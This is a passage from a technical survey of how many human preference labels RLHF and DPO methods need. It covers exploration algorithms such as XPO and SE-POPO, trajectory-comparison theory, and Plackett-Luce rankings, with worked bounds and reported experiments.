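The last three methods learn directly from the reward model's scores. Preference distillation turns the scores into win probabilities, and REBEL fits the differences between them. REBEL declines after the third round because it measures the penalty from the previous round's policy instead of π0, so each round applies the reward again. With exact updates, K rounds produce π0 exp(Kηr), which concentrates on a single answer as K grows. Calibration subtracts from the reward what the policy has already learned. On-policy DPO avoids the problem by keeping π0 as its reference in every round.

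These results support repeated sampling, but they do not measure how many labels it saves. In the summarisation test, the on-policy model received five times as many labelled comparisons as the offline one. On the chat task, one round of on-policy DPO scored below three passes of offline DPO, and on-policy DPO moved ahead only as it received new labels. A direct test of the theory would give both methods the same number of labels and vary that number. It would also need a penalty weak enough for poor coverage to be a serious problem, since the predicted saving depends on how badly π0 covers the target.

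## Exploration and the cost of a wide reward range

On-policy sampling improves coverage from round to round, but only once the better answers have begun to appear. If the reference policy almost never gives them, annotators may label thousands of comparisons without seeing one. *Exploration* means choosing answers partly for how informative their labels will be. With exploration, the number of labels needed can stop depending on how rare the better answers are, though the amount of computation still does. Labels also provide very little information when one answer is far better than the other, because the annotator's choice is nearly certain. This can make the number of labels needed grow exponentially with the reward range, depending on which answers annotators compare.

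### A better answer that never appears

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can fail on a problem with one prompt and two answers, whose rewards are 1 and 1/2. The reference policy π0 gives the better answer with probability e^(−η/8), or about once in 22,000 tries at η = 80. The learner considers only π0 and the best penalised policy, π*. In each round it samples two answers from its current policy, gets a preference label and refits by DPO.

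Starting from π0, nearly every pair contains the worse answer twice. The DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 for every policy, so π* and π0 tie on these pairs, and in this example DPO keeps π0 when there is a tie. After 11,000 rounds, there is still a 37% chance that the better answer has not appeared. Until it does, the learner's penalised value stays at 0.5, while π* has a value of 0.875. If annotators had compared the two answers directly, about 100 labels would have been enough to identify the better one with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

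Foster and colleagues state the general form of this lower bound. If rewards lie between 0 and B, and C is the largest value of π*(a|x)/π0(a|x), online DPO needs at least on the order of min(C, e^(ηB)) labels on some problem. Consistent with this, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a term for the complexity of the reward class from the earlier bound on greedy sampling's total loss, but the factor e^(2η) remains.

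### Optimism about comparisons

An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable reward function that is consistent with its data. The learner does well if that function is right, and otherwise it can use the resulting labels to rule the function out. Pessimistic MLE does the opposite, which suits fixed data because no new labels can correct an overestimate.

Like the confidence bounds for fixed comparisons, optimism has to concern a difference between rewards. Let r be a candidate reward, π_r its best penalised policy and V_r(x) the penalised value of π_r on prompt x when r is the reward. For any answer b, the identity behind DPO gives

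V_r(x) − r(x, b) = −(1/η) log(π_r(b|x)/π0(b|x)).

The left side is the most the learner could improve on b if r were the true reward. It is large exactly when π_r gives b low probability. The learner can therefore be optimistic by preferring policies that give low probability to answers from π0.

*Exploratory preference optimisation* (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, turns this into a small change to online DPO.

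1. Draw a prompt x_i, and sample one answer from the current policy and another, b_i, from π0.
2. Ask an annotator to compare them.
3. Choose the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all comparisons so far plus α Σ log π(b_i|x_i), where α > 0 sets the amount of optimism.
4. After the last round, return whichever of the policies has the highest penalised value, estimated on separate data.

In the two-answer example, the first comparison is almost certainly between two copies of the worse answer. The DPO losses of π0 and π* are again equal, but log π(b) is about 0 for π0 and −30 for π*. XPO therefore switches to π* after one label and from then on compares the better answer with the worse one.

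The guarantee replaces coverage by π0 with *coverability*. For a class of policies, this is the smallest C_Π for which some single distribution μ satisfies π(a|x)/μ(a|x) ≤ C_Π for every policy and answer. The learner does not need to know μ. With N policies, one of which is π*, XPO needs about

(V + B)² e^(4B) C_Π (log N)/ε²

labels, up to logarithms, where V bounds the size of the policies' implicit rewards. C_Π is at most 2 in the example, however rarely π0 gives the better answer. No factor of e^η appears, so the penalty can be weak enough for the guarantee to carry over to plain reward.

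C_Π can still be huge for a language model, since the only general bounds on it are the number of possible answers and e^(ηV). It is small when the policies in the class are similar to one another. For policies that are linear in d features, Foster and colleagues state that XPO needs d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring the dependence on the reward range.

Two groups proposed similar bonuses at the same time, Cen and colleagues with VPO and Zhang and colleagues with SELM. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing body of work that adds optimism to DPO. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives the same reason for adding optimism, that a policy's own randomness may never produce the best answer.

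### Few labels can require many samples

XPO's bonus takes one line of code, but it makes the training objective non-convex. Gradient descent may then stop at a policy that is not the minimiser, whereas the theorem assumes the exact minimiser. Foster and colleagues show that a better analysis alone would not remove this difficulty.

Their first result concerns a single prompt with one hidden good answer among very many. The learner can sample from any policy in a class with d weights, but it knows the features only of answers it has already sampled. A policy seldom produces the hidden answer unless its weights are close to the right ones. The learner can either search through the possible weights, which takes a number of samples exponential in d, or sample from π0 until the hidden answer appears, which takes about C samples. When B = 1, d is at least η³, and the learner requests feedback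 on far fewer answers than exist, it needs at least on the order of min(C, e^(η/2)) samples.

Foster and colleagues accept this drawback in their algorithm, *SpannerSampling*. It first draws many pairs of answers from π0 and requests feedback only when the difference between two answers' features is unlike those already in the data. The number of requests depends on the dimension and the required precision, not on how many pairs are drawn. The algorithm then fits a reward and samples from the corresponding policy, ignoring the estimated reward wherever it is still too uncertain after the first phase. It does this by drawing answers from π0 and accepting each with a probability that grows with the answer's estimated reward.

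With numerical ratings, SpannerSampling needs about ηB²d²/min(ε, 1/η) labels, which is the fast 1/ε rate when ε is small. The bound on samples is about Cη²B² times the square of the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, C = 22,000 and ηB = 10, this is 220 trillion samples, ignoring constants. The finished policy also takes a lot of compute to run, because each answer requires about C draws from π0. If the best policy also has a suitable form token by token, a variant depends on the largest ratio for a single token instead of on C. Doubling the probability of each of 100 tokens gives a token ratio of 2 but makes the whole answer about 10^30 times as likely.

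A second result covers methods that explore with policies from the class, including any method that finds its next policy by minimising a loss over the class. XPO is one of these methods. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, none of them can guarantee both a polynomial number of labels and a running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and e^η. The result concerns the hardest problems, so XPO may still train well on ordinary ones.

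### When the label is nearly certain

XPO's bound still contains e^(4B). Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model, and every earlier guarantee had it. As with fixed comparisons, the factor comes from the curvature of the logistic function, which is p(1 − p) when the first answer wins with probability p.

One label provides p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the reward gap between two answers, where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first. Estimating the gap with a standard error of s therefore takes about 1/(s²p(1 − p)) labels. For s = 0.5, that is 16 labels when the answers are equally good and p(1 − p) is 0.25, but about 88,000 when their rewards differ by 10 and p(1 − p) is about 0.000045.

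Suppose a prompt has a typical answer with reward 0 and two excellent ones with rewards 9 and 10. The excellent answers beat the typical one 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. If annotators only compare each excellent answer with the typical one, it takes about 150,000 labels to tell with 95% confidence which excellent answer is better. If they compare the two excellent answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time and about 10 labels are enough.

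The order of the labels therefore matters as much as their number. XPO always takes one answer from π0, so most of its comparisons may be one-sided once its policy improves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this is a real weakness of such methods rather than a product of loose proofs. Their examples include questions with a single correct answer, where a right answer beats a wrong one almost every time.

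### Comparing with a stronger opponent

Chen and colleagues propose *SE-POPO*, which replaces π0 as the opponent. It runs in about B stages. In each stage, every comparison pairs an answer from the current policy with one from a fixed policy called the sampler. The sampler is π0 in the first stage and the output of the previous stage after that.

Within a stage, the learner is optimistic about win rates instead of rewards. It chooses the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of the labels plus α times the predicted rate at which that reward's best penalised policy beats the sampler. Labels measure win rates directly, so no exponential factor enters. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in win rate against the sampler is of order

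√(dT log N) + (T/η) KL(π_best ‖ π0),

up to logarithms, where π_best is the best policy for plain reward and N is the number of candidate rewards. A rare best answer affects only the second term, where its rarity appears inside a logarithm, and a large η makes that term negligible.

A high win rate against a weak opponent guarantees progress, though not a good reward, as the answers with rewards 9 and 10 show. Suppose the best answer almost always beats the sampler's answer. Then an answer that beats the sampler's 90% of the time is within 10 percentage points of the best win rate, and its reward is 2.2 higher than the sampler's. The proof needs a rise of only 1 per stage, so after about B stages the sampler's reward is within 1 of the best on most prompts.

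Comparisons with this sampler are informative. Chen and colleagues prove that if an answer's reward exceeds the sampler's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20B times its shortfall in win rate. When the answers are close in reward, the bound holds because the logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.149 for reward gaps between −1/2 and 3/2. In the remaining cases, the win rates differ by at least 1/20, so 20B times the difference is at least B, which no reward shortfall can exceed.

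The final bound for plain reward is of order

dB⁷(log N)/ε².

The expected loss after the last stage is of order B³√(d(log N)/T). Setting this equal to ε gives T proportional to B⁶ for each stage, and there are about B stages, so the total grows roughly as B⁷. The table compares this factor with XPO's exponential factor and with e^B, the approximate number of labels needed to estimate a reward gap of B to within about 1.

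| Reward range B | XPO, e^(4B) | SE-POPO, B⁷ | One gap of size B, e^B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 130 | 7 |
| 5 | 490 million | 78,000 | 150 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^17 | 10 million | 22,000 |

SE-POPO has the better guarantee at every reward range shown, but both bounds are loose. B⁷ does not fall below e^B until B is about 22, so the theorem shows how the number of labels grows with B, but not whether SE-POPO saves labels at moderate ranges.

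To prove the bound, Chen and colleagues also assume that the win probability is linear in d features of the prompt and both answers. A reward that is linear in d features does not generally make the win probability linear, because the logistic function is curved. Their appendix replaces d with a more general measure of how hard the preferences are to learn, but the number of labels is polynomial in B only if that measure is too.

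### Which uncertainty a comparison reduces

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines how to choose pairs through two cases in which optimism fails. In the first, a prompt has three answers with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and π0 gives each with probability 1/3. VPO measures its optimism relative to a fixed policy, which in this example usually gives the best answer, but it samples both answers from the current policy. If the first pair doesn't include the best answer, the other two answers' rewards relative to it remain uncertain. VPO then gives those two nearly all the probability and keeps comparing them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the best answer.

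With probability at least 16%, this continues for e^(ηB)/2 rounds (about 11,000 when ηB = 10), and VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first. Optimism causes the failure, since π0 would have produced the best answer soon enough.

XPO takes one answer from π0, which fixes this example but fails on another. In the second example, the three answers have rewards 0, B and B − 2, and π0 gives each of the two good answers with probability 1/κ. For up to min(κ, e^B/2) rounds, there is at least a 1 in 64 chance that the opponent is always the poor answer and never wins. The learner then cannot tell the two good answers apart and loses at least 0.01 in each round after the first. These constants are small, but the bound proves that a learner with a fixed weak opponent can need exponentially many labels. SE-POPO changes its opponent after the first stage, so it can then compare the two good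 answers.

Li and Yan change the comparison policy in every round. Their method compares an answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and it measures optimism relative to the latest policy. The new policy favours answers that might be much better than its predecessor's, so comparing answers from the two policies tests whether the new ones are much better.

They prove a guarantee for one prompt with A answers. The average penalised loss over T rounds is at most of order

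κ^(1/η) T^(−1/(2 + 1/η)),

times a polynomial in A, B and log T, when T is large. Here κ describes how far π0 departs from annotators' preferences. If annotators strongly prefer one answer to another, π0 gives the preferred answer at least 1/κ times as often as the other. With κ = 22,000 and η = 10, the factor κ^(1/η) is only 2.7.

Reaching an average loss of ε therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε^(2 + 1/η), which is 1/ε^2.1 at η = 10 and 1/ε³ at η = 1. A stronger penalty slows this rate but speeds up the η/ε rate. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind, but they do not prove it. The exponent is close to 2 at common settings. They cite penalty weights of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which correspond to η between 50 and 100.

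The polynomial dependence on A is a more serious obstacle for language models, because the number of possible answers is extremely large. The guarantee also covers only one prompt, and Li and Yan leave the extension to many prompts as an open problem.

| Method | Answers compared | What it must compute | Language-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Current policy and π0 | DPO loss with a non-convex bonus | Yes, with different pairs |
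| SpannerSampling | π0, then a truncated policy and π0 | About C draws from π0 per answer | None |
| SE-POPO | Current policy and a sampler updated about B times | DPO loss with a bonus that needs fresh answers at each training step | Yes, simplified |
| Li and Yan's method | Previous and current policy | Best reward function over all A answers, with a non-convex objective | None |

### Tests on language models

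Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a preference model in place of human annotators. XPO had a length-corrected score of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.3% for DPO with the same amount of data. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They warn that a new random seed can change either score by 3 or 4 points, so these gains may be noise. They also departed from the theory by sampling both answers from the current policy, and they set the bonus to zero in the third round.

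Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on prompts from UltraFeedback. The full SE-POPO bonus was too slow because it requires the model to generate new answers throughout training. They dropped the part that requires new answers and kept a bonus that lowers the probability of the sampler's answers. This change preserves the guarantee when the penalty is weak. The table gives results after three rounds.

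| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

The same reward model supplied the training labels and scored the first two columns, where SE-POPO leads DPO by about one point. The lead is larger in the last column, but Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights for XPO and SE-POPO based on AlpacaEval performance, and DPO has no such weight. SE-POPO's answers were also about 4% longer than DPO's.

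All three methods compared two answers from the current policy, and SE-POPO had no fixed sampler within a stage. The results therefore compare the bonuses and do not test the staged choice of opponents that gives SE-POPO its polynomial bound. Neither team varied the reward range or measured how many labels each method needed to reach a given score.

A separate experiment by Chen and colleagues tests the choice of opponent, using DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the model trained on pairs with both answers from the current policy beat the original model 91.2% of the time, against 89.4% when one answer in each pair came from π0. The difference in average reward was larger, at −0.02 for the first method and −2.63 for the second. The published table swaps these two rewards, but the main results give −0.02 for the same DPO set-up with both answers from the current policy, and Chen and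 colleagues also write that the model trained against π0 stopped improving.

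## Comparing whole trajectories

Every bound so far treats an answer as a single action. A robot or a game-playing agent takes many actions, and its surroundings change after each one, partly at random. People then compare sequences of actions instead of single answers. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, but the theory usually assumes that they compare two complete runs. A label then depends on the sum of many rewards and does not show which steps earned the reward. The learner must also learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, but it can do this without asking people for labels.

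### Adding up rewards over a horizon

The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. An agent observes a state s_1, takes an action a_1 and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s_1 and a_1. It repeats this for H steps, where H is the *horizon*. The resulting sequence τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H) is a *trajectory*, and its *return* r*(τ) is the sum of the rewards r*(s_h, a_h). The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

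P(τ ≻ τ′) = σ(r*(τ) − r*(τ′)).

A language model that writes one token at a time also fits this description, with the text so far as the state. The current text and the chosen token determine the next state, so the earlier sections could treat a whole answer as one action.

If the reward is linear in d features, a trajectory's return is linear in the sum of its features, so Zhu and colleagues reuse their analysis almost unchanged. The input u_i is now the difference between the summed features of two trajectories, and the error in the weights is still of order (1/γ)√(d/n). If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute each policy's expected total features and apply pessimistic MLE as before.

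The curvature γ does change. Each step's reward lies between −LB and LB, so two returns can differ by as much as 2HLB, and the worst-case curvature becomes

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2HLB) + e^(−2HLB)).

The number of labels contains 1/γ². The table shows this factor when each reward lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Horizon H | Largest difference in return | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 91 |
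| 50 | 10 | 490 million |
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10^17 |

The factor grows with the range of the return, not with the number of steps itself. If a task gives a reward of at most 1, and only at the end, the factor stays the same however long the task takes.

### Fixed data must cover trajectories

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism to any class of reward functions, including rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. Its algorithm, *FREEHAND*, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. For each policy, it finds the reward function in this set that gives the policy the lowest return relative to the trajectories in the data. It then outputs the policy whose lowest value is highest.

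If the transition probabilities are known, about

Cκ²(log N)/ε²

labels bring the learned policy within ε of any chosen target policy. Here κ = 1/γ, N is the covering number of the reward class, and C measures coverage. C is at most the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data.

That ratio can be very large. Suppose the data come from a policy that takes each of two actions half the time, while the target policy always takes the first. The ratio is then 2 for a single step but 2^H for a trajectory of H steps, or about a million when H = 20.

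Offline learning from observed rewards usually needs only *per-step coverage*, which compares how often the target policy and the data visit each state and action at each step. The group proves that per-step coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory comparisons. For any per-step ratio above 1, there are problems on which every method loses at least a fixed amount, no matter how many labels it has.

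A two-step example shows how this can happen. At each step the agent goes left or right. One direction gives a reward of 1 at both steps and the other gives 0, but the learner does not know which is which. Every trajectory in the data goes left then right, or right then left. All of them have a return of 1, so every preference label is random, with equal odds either way. The best policy goes in the rewarded direction twice for a return of 2, but the learner cannot tell from the data which direction that is. This happens even though per-step coverage is good, since each direction appears half the time at each step. Exact returns would not help either, but the reward of a single step would identify the better direction.

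Features can make C much smaller than the largest ratio, because comparing some trajectories then gives information about others. For unrestricted rewards, a second lower bound shows that the loss after n labels is at least of order √((C − 1)/n), where C is now the largest ratio.

FREEHAND is hard to run with neural networks because it must find the worst reward function for every policy, and also the worst transition model when transitions are unknown. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces this search with a game between two players. One picks a reward function that lowers the policy's return relative to the data, with a penalty for departing from the maximum likelihood estimate. The other updates the policy to raise its return. The penalty is the average change in the estimated gap in return between pairs of trajectories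 in the data, so computing it requires no new labels.

The guarantee still requires coverage of trajectories. The method performs about as well as existing ones on simulated control tasks, so its advantage is that it is a practical algorithm with a guarantee.

### Exploring before asking anyone

An agent that can act in its environment can collect its own data. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from the group behind FREEHAND, separates learning about the environment from learning what people want. Its algorithm, *REGIME*, assumes a linear reward and has four steps.

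1. Let the agent explore without labels until it has a model of the transitions that is accurate for every policy under consideration.
2. Use this model to predict each policy's average total features. Choose the two policies whose features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have covered least, and repeat until there are n pairs of policies. Then run both policies in each pair once.
3. Ask people to compare the two trajectories in each pair.
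4. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood, and return the policy with the highest estimated return in the learned model.

People take part only in the third step, so they can label all the pairs in parallel. The choice of pairs does not depend on any reward, so a developer can reuse the trajectories for a different task by collecting new labels.

Leaving out the horizon, the size of the features and logarithms, REGIME needs about

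κ²d²/ε²

labels. Part of this is familiar from the bound dΛ²/ε² for pessimistic MLE. The choice of pairs keeps Λ² at about d in every direction, which turns dΛ² into d².

With S states and A actions, REGIME needs on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs. More states or actions increase the number of pairs but not the number of labels. An earlier online method by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee needs a label for every pair. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features, returns between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, REGIME needs about 20 billion pairs and 1 million labels, ignoring constants.

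This example uses κ ≈ 5, from the definition of κ as the largest value of 1/σ′ over possible differences in return. The paper's explicit formula has twice the maximum return in its exponents, which would make κ about 10. With returns of up to 10, even the definition's smaller value is about 22,000, and the labels then outnumber the trajectories needed to learn the environment. The full label bound also grows as H⁵ when each step has its own d weights.

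REGIME's bounds do not count computation. Kang and Oh describe the search for the most informative pair of policies as intractable.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, which avoid the exponential factor. They assume that annotators judge each action by the expected return if every later action were optimal. The exponent then depends on the largest loss in return from a single mistake, instead of the largest return. If returns reach 100 but no single mistake lowers the return by more than 1, κ falls from about 10^43 to 5. However, annotators must foresee the results of optimal play, and many tasks use preference learning precisely because nobody knows the best strategy.

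### Turning comparisons into rewards

REGIME learns the whole environment before requesting any labels. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) instead uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to explore. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, a *preference-to-reward interface* supplies an approximate value.

1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory, τ_0, as a baseline. Begin with all candidate reward functions.
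2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, check whether the remaining candidates nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ_0). If they do, return that value without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, collect m comparisons of τ with τ_0 and convert the share of wins into a reward gap. If τ wins 73 out of 100, for example, the estimated gap is about 1. Return this gap and discard the candidates that fit the measured gaps badly.

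The interface seldom has to ask. With d features, the candidates can disagree substantially on only about d trajectories before the measured gaps rule out most of them. For general reward classes, a quantity called the *eluder dimension* takes the place of d. The total number of labels is of order

d²κ²/g²,

where g is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards.

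Wang and colleagues' conclusion that learning from preferences requires little or nothing extra is correct for episodes, but the number of comparisons can be far larger. In one of their examples, with S states and A actions, annotators compare the immediate rewards of single state-action pairs. Learning takes about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. For 100 states, 10 actions and H = 20, that is 8 million/ε² episodes and at least 6.4 billion/ε² comparisons, since κ is never below 4.

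Much of this difference comes from how general the reduction is. If no features link the rewards, a learner can compare each of the SA pairs with a baseline until it has estimated every gap to within about ε/H. This takes about κ²H²SA/ε² labels. In the example with κ = 4, that is 6.4 million/ε², which is close to the number of episodes.

Comparing whole trajectories is harder because κ can grow like e^H when returns range up to H. The fixed baseline τ_0 adds to the problem because, once the agent has improved, its trajectories beat τ_0 almost every time. Taking one answer from the reference policy causes the same problem in XPO.

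### Why noise can help

The interface converts win rates into reward gaps through the function σ that links them, so σ must be known and must have a positive slope over the whole range of returns. Wang and colleagues show that if either condition fails, even unlimited comparisons may not identify the best policy.

Suppose a safe action leads to a middling outcome, while a risky action leads to the best outcome, worth 1, or the worst, worth 0, with equal probability. The risky action is better if the middling outcome is worth 0.4, but the safe action is better if it is worth 0.6. Annotators who never make mistakes rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, so their comparisons can't tell the learner which action is better. If annotators do make mistakes, the two cases can be distinguished under the Bradley-Terry model, because the rate of mistakes depends on the difference in value between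 outcomes. But the learner can't calculate that difference from the rate of mistakes if σ is unknown.

When the learner takes a single action and there are no random transitions, the ranking alone determines the best answer. With random transitions, the learner has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones, so it also needs to know how large the differences between them are.

### Comparing batches without estimating rewards

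Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, handle random outcomes by having the annotator compare two batches of M trajectories and say which has the higher average return. The main analysis assumes that annotators never err, but an average over many trajectories reflects how likely each outcome is as well as how good it is.

Their algorithm, *BSAD*, works backwards from the last step.

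1. Explore so as to reach every state at the current step as often as possible.
2. In each state, choose two actions that might be best. Take each one M times, following the policy already learned for all later steps.
3. Ask the annotator which batch is better on average, and update the win rates.
4. When one action in every state has beaten all its rivals with high confidence, record these actions and move back one step.

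BSAD never estimates a reward function. Its guarantee requires M, the number of trajectories in each batch, to be large enough for the best action to win most comparisons. In one example, a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and pays 0.9 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 1. The risky action is worth 1.81 on average but loses 90% of comparisons between single trajectories. It wins more than half of batch comparisons only when each batch has at least 7 trajectories.

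In general, a batch size of order D²/Δ² is enough, where D is the largest return and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and any other action. If D = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that is 10,000 trajectories per batch, ignoring constants. Nobody could watch that many, so counting labels greatly understates the work. The annotator would need some summary of each batch, such as a success rate.

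With batches of this size, BSAD finds the best policy in about

SA³H³D²/(Δ²p²)

episodes, where p is the probability of reaching the least accessible state under the policy that reaches it most often. Zhang and colleagues describe learning from preferences as almost no harder than learning from rewards, apart from polynomial factors in A and H. For comparison, they list a bound of H³SA/(Δ²p) for MOCA, an algorithm that observes rewards. BSAD's bound is larger by a factor of A²D²/p, which is 1,000 with 10 actions, p = 0.1 and returns of at most 1.

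They also ran a simulation based on the example above. BSAD settled on the wrong policy with batches of 2 or 4, but with larger batches it learned about as fast as Q-learning, a standard method that uses observed rewards. BSAD took 0.17 seconds, compared with 5.9 for the preference-to-reward interface and 4.6 for REGIME. The test had only two steps, and its design makes single comparisons misleading, which favours a method that compares batches.

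### When preferences are hardly harder than rewards

The four methods rely on different conditions. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last three rows also omit the confidence level. It also omits REGIME's dependence on H and assumes M is large enough for BSAD.

| Method | One label compares | Labels | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Two trajectories from fixed data | Cκ²(log N)/ε² | The data cover the target policy's trajectories |
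| REGIME | Two trajectories chosen for coverage | κ²d²/ε² | Linear reward and free exploration |
| Preference-to-reward interface | A new trajectory and a fixed baseline | d²κ²/g² | Known σ with a positive slope |
| BSAD | Two batches of M trajectories | SA³H³/p² | Annotators judge averages without error |

The claim that learning from preferences is hardly harder than learning from rewards holds best for the amount of experience an agent needs when it can explore freely. It also holds for the number of labels if the reward has few features, annotators' noise follows a known formula and returns have a narrow range. When returns are large, κ² can make labeling the main burden. With fixed data, the claim can fail completely, because trajectory labels may not identify the best policy even when rewards for each step would.

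### What longer horizons cost

Researchers know more precisely how the amount of data needed grows with H when rewards are observed and the objective includes a KL penalty. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) extends the one-step penalised rates to long sequences with random transitions. The learner has a fixed dataset that records the reward and the next state after every action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so H is an effective horizon rather than a fixed number of steps.

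Suppose there are K state-action pairs, and the best penalised policy visits none of them more than C times as often as the data do. Liu proves that, for small ε, some problems require at least on the order of

KCH³ · min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

recorded steps. With H = 1, this has the same form as the bound of Ji and colleagues for separate prompts. Doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by eight.

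A pessimistic method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when η is at most about 0.71/H. For weaker penalties, its general guarantee grows as H⁴, although H³ is enough once every relevant pair has sufficient data and ε is small compared with 1/η. The range where the bounds match is narrow in practice, because under such a strong penalty the best policy can at most roughly double the reference policy's probability of an action.

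Liu checked the dependence on H in a simulation with η = 1/(8H) and a fixed amount of data. The theory predicts that the loss grows as H² when the pessimistic penalty accounts for the variance of the data, and as H³ with a simpler penalty. The fitted exponents were 2.16 and 3.06. A method without pessimism did better than both pessimistic methods on this problem, so the simulation supports the predicted growth but not the need for pessimism.

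Random transitions also weaken the coverage a reference policy provides. If transitions are deterministic and the horizon is fixed, the best penalised policy makes no trajectory more than e^(ηH) times as likely as the reference policy. With random transitions there is no such limit, because small differences between the policies can accumulate over a long chain of unlikely events.

Liu proves a weaker form of coverage that still holds. An event with probability p under the best policy has probability at least

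e^(−2.75ηH) · p^(1 + 6ηH)

under the reference policy. For strong penalties, this is enough to learn from the reference policy's own data without assuming coverage, but the number of steps may grow faster than 1/ε. At ηH = 0.5, the bounds allow an exponent anywhere between about 1.02 and 4.

Liu's lower bounds also apply to learning from preferences. In the problems used to prove them, the rewards are always the same and only the transition probabilities are unknown. Labels on the recorded trajectories would add no information about those probabilities, so a learner with preferences needs at least as many steps from the reference policy as one with rewards. These steps need no labels, so the factor H³ increases the amount of experience needed but not the human time.

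The bounds from FREEHAND and REGIME do not determine how the number of labels must grow with H. FREEHAND's lower bounds depend on coverage and the number of labels but not on H, while REGIME's upper bound contains H⁵ as well as κ², which may itself be exponential in H. A sharp bound would have to treat the length of a trajectory separately from the range of its return, because a long task with one small reward at the end does not have the exponential factor.

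## Rankings of several answers and deliberately chosen questions

A comparison of two answers provides at most one bit of information. A developer can get more from each request by asking annotators to rank several answers, or by choosing which pairs to ask about. Theory supports both methods, although a ranking provides much less information than the number of pairs in it suggests. Experiments have had mixed results on whether choosing the pairs deliberately saves labels.

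### The Plackett-Luce model

The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. The annotator picks the best of K answers, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of the ranking a_1 ≻ a_2 ≻ … ≻ a_K is

Π_j exp(r*(x, a_j)) / (exp(r*(x, a_j)) + … + exp(r*(x, a_K))),

with one factor for each pick. If three answers have rewards 1, 0 and 0, the annotator ranks the first one top 58% of the time. The other two are then equally likely to come second.

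The random-utility account of Bradley-Terry extends to rankings. The annotator adds one Gumbel error to each answer's reward and sorts the totals, so any two answers in the ranking obey the Bradley-Terry formula. But pairs with an answer in common are not independent, because they share that answer's error. With three equally good answers, A beats C half the time overall, but two-thirds of the time when A has beaten B.

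### Full likelihood or separate pairs

Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a linear reward to n rankings. The first maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood. The second splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits them as if they were independent comparisons, as InstructGPT's developers did. With M now averaged over all the pairs in every ranking, the bounds on the squared error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M² are of order

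- K⁴d/(γ²n) for the full likelihood, with γ = e^(−4LB), and
- d/(γ²n) for separate pairs, with γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

Pessimistic MLE works with either estimate, and its loss is again the error bound multiplied by the coverage factor Λ. For K = 4 and LB = 1, the first bound requires about 8,400 times as many rankings as the second, ignoring constants.

A third theorem reverses the order, showing that the full likelihood is at least as accurate as splitting when n is large. As n grows, both estimates become normally distributed around θ*. The full likelihood has covariance I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information in one ranking, and no regular estimator has a smaller covariance in the limit. Splitting has covariance Σ⁻¹E[GGᵀ]Σ⁻¹/n, where Σ is the average curvature of the split loss and G is its gradient on one ranking. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal Σ and this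 covariance would reduce to Σ⁻¹/n, but pairs from the same ranking share errors, which makes it larger.

The two kinds of result disagree because a finite-sample bound must cover the worst case, while the asymptotic result uses the actual averages. The curvature of the Plackett-Luce loss depends on products of two choice probabilities, each of which can be as small as e^(−2LB)/K. A proof that assumes the smallest curvature together with the largest gradient introduces powers of K into the bound, even though the two extremes need not occur together. Zhu and colleagues consider the factor K⁴ likely to be loose.

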